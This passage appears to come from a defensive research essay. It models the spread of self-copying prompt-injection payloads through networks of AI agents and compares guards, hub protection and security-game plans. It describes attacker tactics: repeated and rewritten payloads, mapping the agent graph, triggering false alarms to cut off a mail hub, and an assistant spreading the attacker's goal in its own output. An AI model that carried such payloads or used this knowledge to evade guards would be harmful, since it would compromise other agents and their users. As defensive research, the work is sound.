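The three defences that watch the whole group have mostly been tested against attackers who argue for wrong answers or promote malicious tools. These attacks make the other agents less reliable but don't require them to carry a payload that copies itself. The tests also count ordinary mistakes as failures. In one G-Safeguard test on common-sense questions, 29% of answers were already wrong or malicious in the opening round. Contagion was weak in INFA-Guard's undefended group of 50, where the failure rate rose only from 13% after the first round to 17% after the third. Cowpox and the foresight-guided defence were tested against an attack that does copy itself, but only in settings where agents interact in random pairs and software copies the image unchanged.

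These results therefore can't supply the probabilities on the links. They do suggest how to include a guard that acts after each round, by treating it as a limit on an infected agent's active lifetime. Suppose an infected agent infects an average of *a* others per round, and the guard finds it and cuts its links at the end of each round with probability *d*. The agent stays connected for an average of 1/*d* rounds, so

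$$R = \frac{a}{d}$$

With *a* = 1 and *d* = 0.8, *R* is 1.25 and the outbreak grows. Even a perfect guard leaves *R* = *a*, because the agent has a full round before the guard acts. If the defender first removes enough links to lower *a* to 0.7, *R* is about 0.88 and the outbreak dies out.

A guard of this kind is least useful at a hub. In the office of sixteen agents, an infected mail agent infects an average of five others in its first round of messages, and cutting it off afterwards doesn't cure them. The defender should still protect the mail agent beforehand and rely on the guard mainly for agents that write to few others.

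### False alarms at a hub

Most alarms may be false when infections are rare. In one test, Ma and colleagues' detector caught 96% of infected agents, flagged 6.7% of healthy ones, and was correct in 86% of its alarms. They say that 70% of the agents in the test carried the attacker's image, but the three detection figures fit an infected share of about 30%. If only 10 of 1,000 agents were infected, the same detector would raise about 10 correct alarms and 66 false ones, so roughly one alarm in eight would be correct.

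A false alarm in their system may delete a few images, but in G-Safeguard it cuts an agent's links. If that agent is a hub, this interrupts many other agents' work. Hubs may also cause more false alarms, because they send more messages. If a guard wrongly flags one healthy message in 1,000, an agent that sends 10 messages a day has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, while a mail agent that sends 500 has a 39% chance. An attacker could exploit this by sending mail that looks suspicious when the mail agent quotes it, so that the guard stops the mail without any agent becoming infected.

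Cutting off a hub is worthwhile if it is expected to save more work than the interruption wastes. Suppose each infection wastes 20 days of work, as in the earlier example. Cutting off an infected mail agent before it sends anything prevents an average of five infections, which saves 5 × 20 = 100 days. If the interruption wastes five days, the cut is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 5% chance of being correct, so a detector that is right in one alarm out of eight is good enough. If the interruption wastes 20 days, the alarm needs at least a 20% chance, and that detector is not good enough. No agent reads what the mail agent's readers write, so cutting the readers' outgoing links would save nothing.

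The defender can also make false alarms less disruptive. INFA-Guard replaces attackers while keeping the network's links in place. When Zhou and colleagues removed the replacement and rewriting step, the failure rate rose to 12.9%, the largest increase from removing any one part of the defence. For the mail agent, a defender could keep a clean standby with the same permissions, so a false alarm would interrupt work only during the handover. The standby should not start by reading the messages that triggered the alarm, because it could be infected by the same payload.

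### Keeping detection outside the agents

The detectors in G-Safeguard and BlindGuard turn messages into numbers and return scores. They don't follow instructions in the text or write anything that the agents read. An attacker may still find wording that gets a low score, but the detector would then miss the payload without spreading it.

Guards that take part in the conversation had mixed results in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. One earlier defence tells agents to challenge each other's answers. In a memory attack on Qwen3 agents, the failure rate was 54% with this defence and 44% without it. Another defence uses a separate agent to review and correct messages. On common-sense questions, it lowered the failure rate from 59% to 27% with GPT-4o-mini agents, but only from 79% to 76% with Qwen3 agents. The reviewer also processed more than twice as much text as the agents it checked, while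 INFA-Guard's language model processed about 7% as much.

But an outside detector needs access to the agents' messages. A company can arrange this for its own agents, but separate owners may refuse to share private conversations, and a defender who controls only a few agents may have to use something like Cowpox. The detector also needs permission to cut links, and anyone who took it over could use that permission to shut down every hub. The defender can reduce this risk by limiting how many links the detector may cut without a person's approval.

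## Testing the plan against an attacker who adapts

In the game so far, the seeder makes one choice, where to start the infection, and the rest is random. A real attacker can keep working after a failure and keep making decisions while the infection spreads.

| What a real attacker can do | What the standard game assumes | What this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | One attack | Small chances of infection add up |
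| Rewrite the payload | Fixed transmission probabilities | The loss rises, and a different agent may need protection |
| Learn the graph | The seeder already knows it | Secrecy protects the defender for less time |
| Direct the spread after entry | Chance decides where the infection goes | The worst case becomes much harder to compute |

### Repeated attempts

If each try has a 20% chance of infecting an agent and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. This estimate is probably too high if all ten tries use the same payload, because agents that refuse once tend to refuse again, as they did in the *AgentWorm* trials.

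Secretly randomizing which hub to protect lowered the expected spread in the nine-agent network from 2.5 to 1.56 agents per attack, but repeated attempts weaken this defense too. Suppose the seeder attacks hub 1 every day. The defender protects hub 2 instead on four days in nine, so the attack takes 2.25 days on average to get through, and then it infects three agents. If the seeder loses nothing by failing and needs only one outbreak, three agents are eventually infected, which is worse than the expected 2.5 from always protecting hub 1. Random protection keeps its advantage if the defender notices failed attempts and can stop the attacker before the next one.

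### Rewritten payloads

An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than one who repeats the same message. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attacks on the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded 13% of the time when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, and 34% of the time at the largest budget. If these were transmission probabilities and each infected agent had five contacts, *R* would rise from 0.65 to 1.7, enough to sustain an outbreak. Real transmission would probably be lower than these rates, as with other injection success rates.

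*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against a program that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The attacks tried to extract secrets, so the results don't measure contagion, but they suggest that anyone reporting a low infection rate for a hardened agent should also report how many attempts the attacker made.

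A better payload can make the predicted loss wrong without changing which agent to protect. Suppose hub 1 is immune and the attacker raises the transmission probability on every link from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected spread from hub 2 rises from 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 to 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, more than a third above the prediction. But if the defender had protected hub 2 instead, the expected spread from hub 1 would be 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so hub 1 is still the best choice.

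The ranking stays the same because the new payload raises the transmission probability equally on every link. It can change if rewriting the payload works better on one group than the other, just as it changed when the two groups ran on different models. For example, if the transmission probability is 0.8 in hub 2's group and 0.5 in hub 1's, protecting hub 1 leaves a spread of 3.4 and protecting hub 2 leaves 3. An attacker who sees the plan will tune the payload for whichever group is still exposed, so the defender needs to know how much tuning can raise the transmission probability in each group.

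An error in the predicted loss matters for the budget even when the ranking of the agents is still correct. To decide whether a guard is worth three days of lost work a year, a defender needs to know the size of the loss as well as the ranking.

### Unequal knowledge of the network

The standard game assumes that the attacker has a complete map of the network. This assumption may be only slightly pessimistic if the attacker can read the agents' messages. In *Illusion*, Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that use such messages to work out which agents write to which in networks arranged as chains, trees and stars. The best attack scored over 0.87 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if the attacker finds every link and adds no false ones.

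Their defence adds decoy links, which carry messages that have little effect on the system's answers. This lowered the best attack's score to 0.62, and the decoys remained hard to filter out even when the attacker knew to look for them. However, a decoy is a real link in the contact graph. The sender writes the message partly from its own output, so an infected sender might include the payload in a message that the receiver then reads. The paper's tests for harmlessness measure the system's answers and accuracy, which would not reveal an infection that crossed a decoy. A defender who uses decoys should add them to the graph before solving the game.

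The seeder may also know more than the defender. Tsai and colleagues (2013) study a seeder who knows the exact network and a defender who knows only which networks are possible and how likely each one is. An earlier version of the paper, *Security Games for Controlling Contagion Under Asymmetric Information* (2013), shows that there is no limit to how much the defender can lose by being wrong about a single link.

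Defenders of agent networks can make a similar mistake. Suppose the seeder has to start at agent A, which the defender can't protect. A writes to B, which has ten readers, and every contact spreads the infection. The defender protects B without knowing that A also writes to C, which has 100 readers. The attack infects A, C and C's 100 readers, for a total of 102 agents. Protecting C instead would have limited the total to 12. Missing that one link causes 90 extra infections, and it would cause 990 if C had 1,000 readers.

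The experiments were more encouraging. In one set, the network had 40 nodes and six links that might or might not exist, which gave 64 possible versions. A defender who solved the game for one or two of these, chosen at random, did almost as well as one who considered all 64. A plan made for one version generally worked about as well on the others, presumably because a few links seldom changed which nodes mattered most.

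The defender did worse when the uncertainty was about which nodes had many extra links. In networks of dense communities, these links sometimes joined otherwise separate communities. The simple methods still came within 10% of the best possible result, but the best plan was only about 10% better than a random one.

The results have the same limit as those from the Afghan contests, because the defenders spread influence instead of making nodes immune. More importantly, the true network was always among the possibilities that the defender considered. A defender who is unsure whether two departments share a folder can solve the game with and without that link. Doing so would not have helped with the package repository in the Hugging Face incident, because nobody had thought of the repository as a link.

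### An attacker who directs the spread

A payload that copies itself without supervision follows whatever contacts the infected agents happen to have. An attacker who stays in touch with infected agents can choose the next target each time. Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi model such an attacker in *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games*. The defender first divides a protection budget among the nodes. The attacker sees the result and captures nodes one at a time, trying to take as many as possible before a deadline. After the first capture, each new node must have a captured neighbour, and capturing it takes

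$$\tau(v) = \frac{d(v) + \phi(v)}{m(v)}$$

Here *d* is the node's number of links, *φ* is its protection, and *m* is the number of its neighbours that the attacker holds. A node with four links and two units of protection takes six units of time to capture if the attacker holds one neighbour, and three if it holds two. The attacker may therefore do best to capture some easy nodes first and use them against a difficult one.

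Finding the best order of attack is NP-complete, so large cases can be intractable. It is manageable when the network is a tree, a star, or a clique, where every node is linked to every other. This difficulty does little to protect the defender, because on networks of 80 nodes an attacker who usually took the quickest available target came close to the best possible result. But the defender can no longer compute the worst case for each plan, which makes planning harder.

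For a clique, the best defence divides protection equally among the nodes. For a star, the defender should put the whole budget into the centre if it can't prevent the first capture, because the attacker has to take the centre first or second.

On more complicated networks, Waniek and colleagues compared rules that divide the budget according to each node's position. Some of the best rules used the Shapley value, a way of sharing credit among members of a group. To calculate it, nodes join a group in random order, and each gets credit for the nodes it newly brings within one link of the group, including itself. A node's score is its average credit across these orders. Two coordinators with the same ten readers share the credit for those readers, whereas counting links gives each full credit. The Shapley score therefore partly corrects the mistake of protecting one hub while another reaches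 the same agents.

On networks of 80 nodes, Shapley-based rules were usually among the best, though the best rule varied with the type of network. Protecting all nodes equally was also fairly effective, while rules that favoured nodes on many shortest paths did poorly. On networks of 1,000 nodes, protecting each node in proportion to its number of links often did better than Shapley-based rules, especially where new nodes tend to link to hubs. The results of the shortest-path rules on these larger networks depended heavily on how the attacker chose targets.

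Giving more protection to nodes with low Shapley scores also worked well in several networks, so these findings don't show that defenders should guard hubs. Most of the rules spread the budget widely instead of fully protecting a few nodes, so the tests provide little evidence about which five agents to isolate completely.

Waniek and colleagues also repeated the game, with the defender moving protection after each round towards the nodes the attacker had just captured. This improved poor plans but made the best ones worse, because the attacker moved to the nodes that had lost protection. Moving protection to the latest point of entry after each incident could weaken a good plan in the same way.

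### When the choice of game does not matter

A defender may not know whether the attacker can see the protection plan. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares three assumptions: the attacker knows exactly where the detectors are, knows nothing about where they are, or has an imperfect belief that the defender can partly shape. In each case the attacker is already inside a computer system at an unknown position and chooses each step towards a critical target. The defender returns at random times, so long routes are risky. At the rates used in the study, an attacker who meets no detector has a 44% chance of completing a two-step route before the defender returns and a 13% chance of completing a five-step route.

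The study includes MiR100, an industrial robot, and Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application. The table also shows results for a simple rule that guards the shortest routes.

| System | Nodes and links | Plans under the three assumptions | Attacker's success with five detectors, game's plan | Attacker's success with five detectors, shortest-route rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiR100 | 16 and 24 | Identical | 2.5% | 16.7% |
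| Unguard | 33 and 57 | Different | 9% | 27.5% |

The MiR100 graph has few routes, and one node lies on every route from one of the entrances to three of the four targets. The attacker's best route is usually the same whatever the attacker believes, so the defender's best plan is usually the same too. Unguard has four largely separate lines of attack, and no single node blocks them all. There, the attacker's beliefs affect which route it chooses and therefore where the defender should place a detector.

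Although the three games agree, a sensible rule can still perform much worse than they do. On the MiR100 graph, the shortest-route rule gave the same node as the games when there was one detector, but with five detectors it left the attacker nearly seven times as likely to succeed.

A defender can make the same comparison for agents by solving the game for a seeder who sees which agents are protected, one who knows only the odds that each is protected, and one who knows nothing. If the best agents to protect are the same in all three cases, the defender doesn't need to know which assumption is right. If they differ, as they did when only two of the nine agents read outside content, planning for the best-informed seeder is the cautious choice. Kouam and Rass show that a plan built around a misled attacker can do better on average, but only if the attacker believes the false signals.

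Their model is a better fit for a seeder who wants to reach the payments agent than for one who wants to infect as many agents as possible. It also assumes that detectors never miss, which is unrealistic when the detector is a guard agent.

### A fair comparison

A defender can check whether the game improves protection by comparing the game's plan with simpler ones in an isolated copy of the system, using harmless payloads.

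| Plan | How it spends the budget |
|---|---|
| Game | Full protection for the agents that the game selects |
| Most connected | Full protection for the agents with the most links |
| Random | Full protection for agents drawn at random, with a new draw for each run |
| Thin protection | A weaker measure for every agent, such as a short warning |
| Structural control | A limit that software enforces on every agent, such as a sandbox |

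The defender should match all five plans on staff time and lost work, even if the plans protect different numbers of agents. If the structural control can't be adjusted to match the others, the defender should report the control's staff time and lost work next to its results.

Thin protection often takes few resources, so it can be a good alternative to making a few agents immune. In the network of nine agents, making hub 1 immune lowers the expected spread to 2.5. A warning that reduced the transmission probability on every link from 0.5 to about 0.26 would lower the spread by the same amount without stopping any messages.

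The structural control belongs in the comparison because it may work when a model's judgement fails. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the only defence that survived was a filter in the application's code, which checked each response before it reached the user and allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Looking for known secrets is easier than recognising a reworded payload, so this result doesn't guarantee that an output filter would stop contagion.

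The defender should finalize all five plans, then have a separate team tune payloads against each one, with the same number of attempts per plan. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates this kind of test for single agents. It treats the agent and its defence as one system and revises an injection according to whether the agent carries it out. A contagion test would instead score each payload by how many agents it infects. The defender should also report results at several query limits, since a plan that withstands 150 queries may fail after more.

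A search for attacks may find nothing because the search itself is weak. In *RAISED* (2026), most searches for optimised attacks on the defended models scored zero on every attempt, so the program had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. A defender can first run the same search on an unprotected copy. If it fails there too, it is too weak to test any of the plans.

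As in the test for contagion, each run should follow the payload over several hops. In one log from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an assistant wrote the attacker's goal from memory into an ordinary report before the attacker's service added anything. A test that delivers the original payload to each agent separately would miss text that the agents write themselves.

The test should also vary the contacts between agents. The defender can calculate the plans from one month's logs and test them on the next month's, including days when a new agent joins or a different one becomes coordinator. If the game's plan performs best only on the month used to calculate it, it fits that month's contacts too closely.

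The tests should also cover several models. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop a payload that stole secrets. It failed to spread on Claude Haiku 4.5 in repeated trials but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. A defender who tested only Haiku 4.5 would have recorded no spread under any plan. If the real system mixes models, at least some runs should use the same mixture.

The defender should test each plan against a seeder who starts from the most damaging entry point the defender can find. The defender should choose that entry point using one set of runs and measure the loss in new ones. If the same runs are used for both, the worst result may partly reflect an outbreak that spread unusually far by chance, and plans with many possible entry points will look worse than they are.

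### What the results would show

The report on each plan should include the average number of infections, the harm they caused, the work lost to protection, and a range of uncertainty for each figure. The defender should calculate these ranges from whole runs, since infections within a run depend on one another. In the network of nine agents, about 55 runs per plan would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between expected spreads of 2.5 and 3. A system in which a few agents cause most of the infections would need more runs, because its outbreaks vary more in size.

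The game adds nothing useful if protecting the most connected agents gives the same infections, harm and lost work across the tuned payloads, changed contacts and different models. To test this, the defender must first decide how large a difference would matter. Suppose that is half an infection per attack. If the 95% interval for the game's advantage runs from −0.2 to 0.3 infections, the defender can simply protect the most connected agents. An interval from −1 to 1.5 would be too wide to show whether the game adds anything useful.

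*Security Games for Controlling Contagion Under Asymmetric Information* argues that researchers should make this kind of comparison before developing complicated methods. It cites an earlier study in which a much simpler method lost an average of only 0.7 points, in games whose best scores ranged from −26 to 17.

If random protection does as well as both the game and the most-connected rule, the agents' positions probably matter little, or the protective measure is too weak for its placement to matter. A test with stronger protection could show which explanation is right. If the structural control prevents as much harm with no more lost work, the defender should apply it to every agent and doesn't need to solve the game.
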